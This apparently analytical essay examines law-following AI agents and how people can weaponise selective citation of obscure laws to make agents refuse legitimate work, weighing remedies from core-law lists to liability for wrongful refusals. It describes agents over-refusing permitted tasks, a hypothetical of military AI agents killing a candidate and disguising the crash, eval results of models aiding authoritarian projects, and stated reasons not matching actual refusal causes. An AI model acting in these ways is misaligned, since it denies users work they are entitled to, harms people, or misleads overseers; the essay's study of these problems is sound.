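A pretextual prosecution depends on officials to carry it out. O'Keefe and colleagues expect AI agents to take over much of those officials' work, perhaps with the power to issue subpoenas, seek indictments and read tax records. If those agents are henchmen, a president who wants a rival charged no longer needs a willing prosecutor. Fear of prison or a lawsuit may also make human officials hesitate, but it would not deter an AI agent.

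In the most extreme example, set in 2032, President Palmer is in a tough race for re-election against Senator Stephens, and she secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill him. The agents take control of his self-driving campaign bus, steer it off a bridge and make the crash look like the work of foreign hackers. Law-following agents would have refused the order.

Punishing Palmer afterwards would not bring Stephens back, and governments are hard to punish because officials have immunities and presidents can issue pardons. Scholars at the Cambridge workshop disagreed about whether lawsuits would make private companies' agents obey the law. But according to the proceedings Lawfare published, few disputed that lawsuits would deter government AI agents less than they deter human officials. This is a good reason to want agents that refuse to break the law in the first place. Their refusals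 may cause a vote on a rent strike to fail, but that harm is small compared with the murder, or even the wrongful jailing, of a candidate.

That tradeoff may not be necessary, because the protection comes mainly from the government's agents, while the landlord writes to private ones. A legislature could hold a prosecutor's agent to a strict standard, as O'Keefe and colleagues want, and let a tenants' association's agent ignore a twenty-five-dollar ordinance. This answers much of the five-premise argument, though it would not stop private developers from making their agents stricter than the law requires.

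Outsiders could still try to obstruct the government's own AI agents. Someone who dislikes disability benefits might cite a neglected paperwork rule to the agent that pays out those benefits. The workshop proceedings describe a more serious danger, in which an autonomous weapon is so cautious about the laws of war that it refuses to attack a lawful target and endangers the allies who rely on it.

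There is some evidence that models will refuse a would-be dictator. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters and tells it to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. In *The Dictatorship Eval*, Hall tested five models in March 2026 on requests such as building a mass surveillance system or finding and targeting a company's critics. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. A government that can choose its supplier could therefore choose one whose model complies, unless the law forbade it.

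### When an unlawful order looks lawful

Palmer's order is easy to recognise as a crime. Suppose instead that the city attorney tells an AI agent to draft a complaint against the tenants' association for collecting dues without a licence. The association has broken a real ordinance, and a city attorney has the authority to bring the case. If he chose the association because it criticised the mayor, the prosecution may violate the constitutional right to free speech. If he chose it because most of its members are black, it may violate the right to equal protection. In either case, his instruction to the AI is worded exactly as an honest city attorney's would be.

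An agent that follows constitutional law as well as city ordinances should refuse the dishonest request. But it would have to know why he chose this target or how he has treated similar groups, and the instruction includes neither fact. Hall presents a more general version of this problem as one side's best argument against making models refuse. A request to streamline content moderation could be ordinary administration or part of a system of repression, depending on context the model can't see.

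Models sometimes overlook the context even when it is available to them. Hall also asked the five models to make small changes to software whose code plainly served an authoritarian purpose, and they nearly always complied. GPT-5.4, which had resisted every direct request, fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for.

*Blind Refusal* found a smaller difference in the same direction. The models it tested helped people get around a rule in 32.9% of cases where the rule's maker had no right to make it, compared with about 24% where the rule was sound but someone applied it unfairly. Pattison and colleagues suggest that models may find it easier to assess whether an authority is legitimate than whether a rule was applied unfairly. If so, agents would be better at refusing a usurper than at refusing an elected official who uses a valid law for a bad reason.

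One method that O'Keefe and colleagues discuss, predicting what a court would decide, could make this worse. Claims of selective prosecution rarely succeed in American courts, so an agent that predicts rulings would expect this prosecution to survive and might conclude that it is lawful. But the Constitution forbids the city attorney to pick a target because of race, even if nobody can prove he did. O'Keefe and colleagues see a similar difficulty with rules that bind the executive branch but will probably never reach a court. They also leave open whether Congress could require federal AI agents to refuse an action that the president, who has the authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, has declared legal.

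An agent in the city attorney's office could, however, be in a much better position than a defendant to detect selective prosecution. It may already have access to the kind of files that the defendants in *Armstrong* could not obtain, and it could discover in seconds that the city has charged nobody under this ordinance since 1958 and that a dozen other associations collect dues in the same way. It could then refuse to draft the complaint, or at least ask for a reason, before the treasurer has received a summons or hired a lawyer. No American court offers her protection that early. But the city attorney decides which files the agent can open, and could have one agent list the association's violations and another, which has never seen the list, draft the complaint.

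## Designing law-following AI to withstand selective citation

If an agent ignored everything it was told about the law, the landlord could not use the 1931 ordinance to stop it from printing the tenants' leaflets, but it would also print leaflets for a swindler. Developers need rules that treat the ordinance differently from laws an agent should never break. Legal scholars have suggested several such rules, and courts have used some of them for centuries. Nobody seems to have tested any of them on an AI agent given a true but selectively chosen citation, so the case for each rests mostly on argument.

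### Following only core laws

The simplest defence is to have an agent refuse only over laws on a short list. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al.) already ranks the central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law above niche rules, and a developer could set a cut-off in that ranking to decide which laws make the list. The handbill ordinance would not be on it, so it would not stop the leaflets from going out.

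A list also gives the landlord fewer provisions to search. With 5,000 provisions, each with a 0.1% chance of applying, he was 99.3% likely to find a violation. With 200 core provisions and the same odds for each, his chance falls to 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%.

Choosing the list by area of law would be a mistake, though. Johnson (2022), in *Dealing with Dead Crimes*, writes about crimes that people openly commit, that officials stopped enforcing long ago and that most people no longer think should be crimes. He notes that civil laws fall into disuse less often because someone with a lawsuit usually finds them useful. A developer who told agents to obey all criminal law and no other law would therefore keep many of the worst candidates for the list, including state bans on swearing in public and on unmarried couples living together. Karsteter (2025) notes that South Carolina still bans minors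 from playing pinball. Listing kinds of conduct, such as killing, theft and fraud, would be better.

Even then, the landlord could argue that collecting dues without a licence is fraud, because the members assume that the association is allowed to collect them. An agent would have to recognise that this stretches the definition of fraud.

The more serious objection is that rules outside any core list also protect people. The rule against storing solvents beside a heater is niche, but an agent that ignored it for that reason might let a warehouse burn down. So an agent should consider how much harm a violation would do, even when the rule isn't on the list.

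### Weighing the harm

Suppose one agent refuses a task whenever the chance of a violation is above 50%. Another multiplies that chance by the harm the violation would do, and refuses only if the result is greater than the benefit of the task. If distributing the leaflets has a benefit of 10, unlicensed leaflets do a harm of 2, and the chance of a violation is 60%, the first agent refuses. The second calculates an expected harm of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which is less than 10, and distributes the leaflets.

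The units are arbitrary and the figures invented, but they show how differently the two rules behave:

| Task, each with a benefit of 10 | Chance of a violation | Harm | Chance × harm | Refuse above 50% | Refuse if chance × harm exceeds benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflets without a licence | 60% | 2 | 1.2 | Stops | Continues |
| The same, with no doubt about the law | 100% | 2 | 2 | Stops | Continues |
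| Payments for a treasurer who may be stealing | 40% | 100 | 40 | Continues | Stops |
| Leaflets that the landlord says incite violence | 3% | 500 | 15 | Continues | Stops |

The severity rule does better than the 50% rule in the first three rows. In the second, the landlord has proved his legal point beyond doubt but still doesn't get what he wants. In the third, the severity rule stops a probable theft that the 50% rule would allow.

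The last row shows how to defeat it. The landlord stops arguing about licences and says that the leaflets will get somebody hurt. The agent gives this only a 3% chance, but 3% of a very large harm is still more than 10. Exaggerating the original harm would be harder, because at a 60% chance of a violation he would have to persuade the agent that the harm was above 16.7, more than eight times its real size. He could also cite many rules at once. Nine licensing rules at 1.2 each come to 10.8, if the agent makes the mistake of adding them together when they all concern the same harmless leaflet.

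A developer can make selective citation less effective by setting a harm estimate for each type of violation before any email arrives, and letting the agent raise it only for facts it has confirmed. The agent can read the leaflet and see that it announces a meeting. A warehouse agent can check the stock list and confirm that the solvents are next to the heater. The rule remains vulnerable when the harm is serious and the agent can't check the facts, so the landlord may sometimes succeed in those cases.

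This agent differs from an AI henchman because it weighs the harm to other people, not the likely penalty to its principal. If the city raised the fine from $25 to $25,000, a henchman would change its decision, even though the leaflets would be no more harmful.

A better objection is that a large enough benefit can outweigh almost any harm. A fraud that did 500 units of harm would be allowed if the task did 1,000 units of good. That is a good reason to keep the core list as well. The agent would refuse clear violations of core laws whatever the benefit, and weigh harm against benefit for everything else.

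### Reading a law by its purpose

In February 1867 a Kentucky sheriff named Kirby boarded a steamboat and arrested a mail carrier whom a grand jury had indicted for murder. The federal government prosecuted Kirby for obstructing the mail. The arrest did delay the mail, but the U.S. Supreme Court held in *United States v. Kirby* (1868) that the law did not cover what he had done.

The Court said that all laws should receive "a sensible construction", and that judges should presume a legislature intended exceptions where a literal reading would be unjust or absurd. It gave two old examples. A law in Bologna that punished anyone who drew blood in the streets did not apply to a surgeon who opened the vein of a man who had collapsed in a fit. An English law against breaking out of prison did not apply to a prisoner who broke out when the prison was on fire.

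An agent that read the 1931 ordinance this way could reasonably conclude that a ban on collecting money from residents was never meant to cover dues an association collects from its own members. It would have more trouble reaching that conclusion about the leaflets, because the council may well have wanted to stop people handing them out, so the association would need to rely on the Constitution to defend distributing them.

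Judges who look for sensible exceptions don't always find them. In 1810 a federal judge in Maryland considered the same wording in an earlier mail law. An innkeeper had refused to release a mail coach's horses until someone paid for their keep, and the judge ruled against him because the law contained no exceptions. Two models, or the same model on two days, might likewise reach different conclusions about the dues.

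Purpose can also make a law broader. The landlord could argue that the council wanted to protect residents from being pressured at their own front doors, and that organising a rent strike is pressure. A developer could deal with this by letting an agent use purpose to narrow a minor law but never to extend it beyond its words. *Kirby* supports that approach, since the U.S. Supreme Court was limiting general terms to avoid oppressive results. The agent would then miss some conduct that legislators would have banned if they had thought of it, but this seems acceptable for twenty-five-dollar offences.

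### When nobody enforces the law

An agent could consider that the city stopped enforcing the ordinance decades ago, instead of arguing about what the council meant. Roman jurists accepted that a statute could lapse this way, by the tacit consent of the people. According to Johnson, West Virginia is the only American jurisdiction that still accepts this kind of lapse, called desuetude, as a defence to a criminal charge.

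Neely (1992), in *Committee on Legal Ethics v. Printz*, set out the state's test. An employee had embezzled nearly $400,000 from an oil company, and the owner's son, a lawyer named Charles Printz, offered not to report him if he paid it back. A 1923 statute made such bargains a crime, and the state bar's ethics committee wanted to reprimand Printz. The court found no prosecution under the statute since 1938 and dismissed the charges. It held that a criminal law can lapse if it meets three conditions:

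1. It forbids only things that are wrong because the law says so, not things that are wrong in themselves.
2. People have broken it openly and widely for a long time.
3. Officials have had a conspicuous policy of not enforcing it.

The first condition keeps the doctrine from applying too broadly. Justice Neely wrote that the state could still prosecute an axe murderer under an obscure statute against axe murder, even if nobody had used it since Lizzie Borden's acquittal in 1893. The legislature can also revive any lapsed law by passing it again.

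In West Virginia, the tenants' association would have a good argument that the licensing law has lapsed through disuse. Licensing is a technical matter, a dozen other groups collect dues without a licence, and the clerk stopped issuing licences long ago. Courts in other states would reject the argument because they think only a legislature may repeal a law. The results can be harsh, as in 2004, when a Virginia court convicted a man of adultery under a law the state had not been enforcing, after his jilted lover told the police about their affair. This looks a lot like selective citation, except that a prosecutor invoked the law instead of an AI.

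The best argument for the majority view comes from the U.S. Supreme Court case *District of Columbia v. John R. Thompson Co., Inc.* (1953). A restaurant in Washington refused to serve Black customers. Laws of 1872 and 1873 made that a crime, but the city had not enforced them for about 75 years. Campaigners led by Mary Church Terrell had sought service there to create a test case, so they too had picked a forgotten law and a particular target. The Court held that the laws were still in force. An agent that disregarded dormant laws would have helped the restaurant turn those customers away.

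West Virginia's first condition is supposed to prevent this, since refusing to serve people because of their race is wrong in itself, but plenty of American judges in 1953 would not have agreed that it was wrong. The condition works only if whoever applies it has sound moral judgment, and developers can't assume that they or their models have it.

A weaker version of the defence avoids part of the problem. The agent treats the lack of enforcement as one reason not to refuse on its own initiative, without declaring the ordinance void, and leaves the city free to prosecute. In the restaurant case, the U.S. Supreme Court said that the hardship of enforcing a forgotten law against innocent people was "only an ameliorating factor in enforcement". That assumes an official can be lenient. When an agent refuses by itself, no official is involved, so only the agent can provide that leniency.

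The agent would also need good information about how a law is obeyed and enforced. A law with no prosecutions may be one that everybody obeys, which is why the Romans required open disregard as well as non-enforcement. A mayor could also end a long period of disuse by prosecuting one association he dislikes. Johnson would discount that prosecution, because he asks whether officials have meaningfully enforced the law for a reason that wasn't a pretext. This rule is sensible, but pretext is hard to prove even for courts, which have witnesses and subpoenas, and it will be harder for an agent that relies on a web browser.

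The association can't easily settle the matter in advance, either. In *Poe v. Ullman* (1961), the Supreme Court declined to rule on Connecticut's ban on contraceptives because the state had almost never enforced it. Lack of enforcement can therefore keep a court from striking down a law that a landlord can still cite.

### Obeying every law or choosing among them

All of these defences require the agent or its developer to decide which valid laws to act on. Kolt and colleagues see a dilemma in that choice. If AI systems comply rigidly, they will sometimes do something unjust or harmful. Human legal systems excuse some minor violations, allow a defence of necessity and occasionally benefit from civil disobedience. Neither the public nor lawmakers want an autonomous car to keep to the speed limit when its passenger is dying. But if AI systems choose which laws to follow, they may make the law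 more uncertain, undermine its equal application and in time erode the rule of law.

The worry about equal application is serious. If one model serves a hundred million people, an unelected developer that tells it to disregard small licensing rules comes close to repealing them. A model that decides case by case might be worse, because it could excuse the groups it favors.

Yet rigid compliance also treats people unequally once they can cite laws selectively. An agent that refuses whenever somebody points out a violation will enforce the ordinance only against associations that have enemies. It could restore equality by searching every code for every user before every task, but then hardly anyone would get anything done. The tenants' association would therefore be treated unequally because the landlord chose which law to cite, even though the agent made no such choice.

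This makes the second half of the dilemma less daunting, at least for minor laws. Someone will exercise discretion, as prosecutors do now, and what matters is whether they do it openly and by a general rule. A developer could publish a rule that its agents refuse over a licensing offence only if they find a real danger to somebody, and apply it to landlords and tenants alike. A legislature could write the rule instead, which would be more legitimate. Kolt and colleagues suggest that AI systems could also follow international human rights where domestic law violates them. That might protect a tenants' meeting, since freedom of assembly is a recognised right, but it would have little bearing on the dues.

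A general rule will sometimes be wrong, and it can be badly wrong. In the U.S. Supreme Court's restaurant case, the fine was only $100, so a rule based on the size of the penalty would have put racial discrimination in the same class as handing out leaflets without a license.

### Checking the claim

Before it has to choose among laws, an agent can treat the landlord's email as a tip and investigate for itself, looking up the ordinance, the court decisions that limit it, the enforcement record and what similar groups do. It should start by asking what legal problems the order raises and how serious they are, because if it asks only whether the landlord is right, it will find that he is. In answering the broader question, the agent will see the ordinance as one small item on a list, next to the decisions that probably void half of it.

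Checking won't defeat a citation that is true and legally sound, and the landlord's whole advantage is that his is both. Checking also takes time, and he could use up the agent's time by sending a new email every hour. But the agent can carry on with the leaflets while it checks, unless the possible harm is serious, and once it has looked into the ordinance it can reuse the answer.

An agent may judge a law correctly and still refuse to help. The models in *Blind Refusal* often discussed what was wrong with a rule and refused anyway. The paper cites research by Zhao and colleagues, which found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. If so, training a model to judge laws better might not change its refusals much. The paper also cites a study of 32 models by Cui and colleagues, in which models with higher safety scores tended strongly to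 refuse harmless requests more often (a rank correlation of 0.89). Developers would have to train agents to act on their legal judgment and test whether they do.

### Does the sender's motive matter?

Someone with a bad motive can still be right about a danger, as in the case of the solvents in the warehouse, and a sacked employee with a grudge may be the only person who knows about a fraud. An agent that dismissed complaints from hostile people would protect wrongdoers, because the people who report them are often their enemies.

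Motive affects how much a complaint proves, because a violation found by searching for any violation at all is poor evidence of serious wrongdoing. Motive also matters when the agent can't confirm a claim. If the landlord writes that he overheard the treasurer admit to stealing, and he would have written that whether or not it was true, the agent has learned very little.

The sender's motive can justify checking more closely and giving less weight to anything that rests on the sender's word, but it shouldn't change the answer once the agent has confirmed the facts. An agent that finds the treasurer has been paying herself out of the dues should stop the payments, even if that pleases the landlord.

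Agents should also check legal claims from friendly senders. If they checked only hostile senders, the landlord would get a friendly tenant to forward the ordinance. A safer design sets a minimum check for every legal claim that could stop a task and adds more checks when there are signs of hostility, such as a vote next Saturday or an offer to drop the matter if the meeting is cancelled.

### Asking a human without stopping

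Waiting for the treasurer's answer can help the landlord by delaying the leaflets, even though asking seems like the obvious compromise and Kolt and colleagues count seeking clarification among the duties of a good AI assistant. Using the earlier figures, if there is a 30% chance that the treasurer won't reply before it is too late to print, the expected loss from waiting is 0.3 × 10 = 3, compared with 1.2 from printing the leaflets without asking.

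The agent can ask without having to wait for a reply. On Thursday morning it could tell the treasurer that a landlord has cited an old ordinance, that the risk looks minor, and that it will place the leaflet order at six o'clock unless she objects. If she is travelling and doesn't see the message until Saturday, the leaflets still arrive in time.

For serious matters the default should be the opposite. If the agent suspects theft, it should not move the money without a reply, and it should probably ask someone other than the treasurer. The landlord then has a reason to make a minor matter look serious, so this defence depends on how well the agent judges harm. Asking too many questions is also more dangerous under this design, because a treasurer who has stopped reading them consents by not replying.

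An AI agent can't realistically consult a human lawyer on every legal question. The workshop proceedings in Lawfare repeat the warning that doing so would make the agent dramatically less efficient.

### Records and appeals

None of this helps when the print shop's agent turns the order away, because the human that agent would ask is the shop's owner, who has no stake in the rent strike. The association needs to know what happened, so the shop's agent could tell it that the shop had stopped the order over a complaint about the 1931 ordinance and invite a reply, much as a video site passes on a takedown notice but without the two-week wait. The association's agent could answer within minutes with the court decisions on leaflets.

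Kolt and colleagues propose requiring AI systems to justify high-stakes decisions that could violate someone's legal rights, and creating channels for reporting cases where an AI system failed to follow the law properly. Scholars at the Cambridge workshop also discussed recording how an agent reached a decision, so that people can contest it. One method they considered is the argument graph, a diagram that connects each step of a legal argument to the statute or case supporting it. The treasurer could then point to the faulty step. Such a record is useful only if it describes what actually caused the refusal, which a model's stated reasons don't always do.

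Records from many users could reveal unequal treatment that a single target, who knows only about its own refused order, could not detect. Suppose print shops' agents refuse 2% of all orders but 6 of the 100 orders from tenants' groups. If the true rate for tenants' groups were also 2%, six or more refusals would happen by chance only about 1.5% of the time.

The records have to include the orders that went ahead. The defendants in *Armstrong* failed because they could show whom the government had charged but not whom it had left alone. To find selective citation, someone would need to know whether agents had filled similar orders for other unlicensed groups, and whether anyone had complained about those orders. The workshop proceedings in Lawfare raise a related danger, that an agent might learn on its own to treat some trait as a sign of criminal intent and refuse a man's request when it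 would grant a woman's. The same records would help to detect that, but they wouldn't show why refusal rates differ. Tenants' groups might be refused more often because they have more enemies, or because they break more ordinances.

An agent's records could harm the people they describe. If an agent logs that the association is violating the 1931 ordinance, a hostile city attorney could subpoena the log instead of searching for evidence. A log that names complainants could expose a genuine whistleblower. To reduce these risks, developers could leave the detailed record with the user and pool only counts of which laws people cite, against what sort of group, and with what result. In small towns, even the counts might identify someone.

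### Penalties for abusive citation

So far the landlord risks nothing by trying, since penalties for false claims don't reach a true one.

The rules for lawyers go further. West Virginia's Rule 4.4, which Neely quotes, forbids lawyers to take steps whose only real purpose is to embarrass, delay or burden someone. A lawyer who sent the email for the landlord might break that rule even though the email was accurate. But he could reply that he also wanted the association to get a licence, and one proper purpose is enough to comply. The rule also doesn't bind a landlord who writes his own email.

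*Printz* also distinguishes asking for what the law provides from using the law to get something else. A theft victim may demand his money back in return for not reporting the thief, but demanding another $20,000 as well is extortion. By analogy, a landlord is within his rights to tell the association to get a licence, but offering to ignore the ordinance if the tenants call off their vote is much closer to extortion. Most attackers will avoid putting such an offer in writing.

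A general penalty for citing laws with a bad motive would scare off people with true complaints, and in the United States a law against truthful statements would probably violate the right to free speech.

A more promising approach is to require a signed statement before an agent stops work over a minor law. The sender would have to give his name and say whether he has a dispute with the target and whether he has complained about anyone else who does the same thing. The landlord must then either reveal that he is citing the law selectively or lie about it, which the law can punish. The agent would still receive anonymous tips and investigate anything serious, but they couldn't hold up an order of leaflets.

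### Who pays when an agent wrongly refuses

Developers will build what their incentives favour. O'Keefe and colleagues list several ways to hold people responsible for agents that break the law, from a duty of reasonable care to strict liability for deploying an agent that isn't law-following. They offer these as options, mainly for high-stakes uses, and none of them makes anyone liable for a wrongful refusal.

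If a developer had to pay only for illegal acts, helping with the leaflets would have an expected cost of 1.2 for it, and refusing would cost it nothing. Unlike the severity calculation, the developer's accounts would omit the benefit of 10, because that benefit goes to the tenants. The developer's cheapest choice would therefore be an agent that refuses.

One remedy is to make companies liable for wrongful refusals too. Participants at the Cambridge workshop overwhelmingly agreed that AI chatbots meet the traditional conditions for fiduciary duties, the duties of loyalty and care that a trustee, for example, owes to a beneficiary. If courts applied those duties to agents, the association might have a claim against the company behind its own agent if the agent dropped its work over a trivial complaint. It would have no such claim over the print shop's agent, which owes its loyalty to the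 shop. Some lawyers also think a fiduciary must obey the law, and if they are right, the association's claim would again depend on the ordinance.

A legislature could instead protect developers whose agents make a reasonable check of a minor legal claim and then carry on with the task. The copyright takedown system does the reverse, protecting companies that remove material. This protection would weaken the pressure on agents to follow small laws, so it should not cover violations that put somebody in danger. The workshop proceedings in Lawfare express doubt that insurers would push developers towards a sensible balance, because insurance doesn't seem to have done much to improve companies' cybersecurity.

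O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest that the law could require developers to disclose which laws their agents must follow. The public could then object to a bad list. The landlord could also use the list to learn which laws are worth citing, but he could find that out anyway by trying ordinances on his own copy of the model until one worked. The tenants have no comparable way to learn why their print job was refused.
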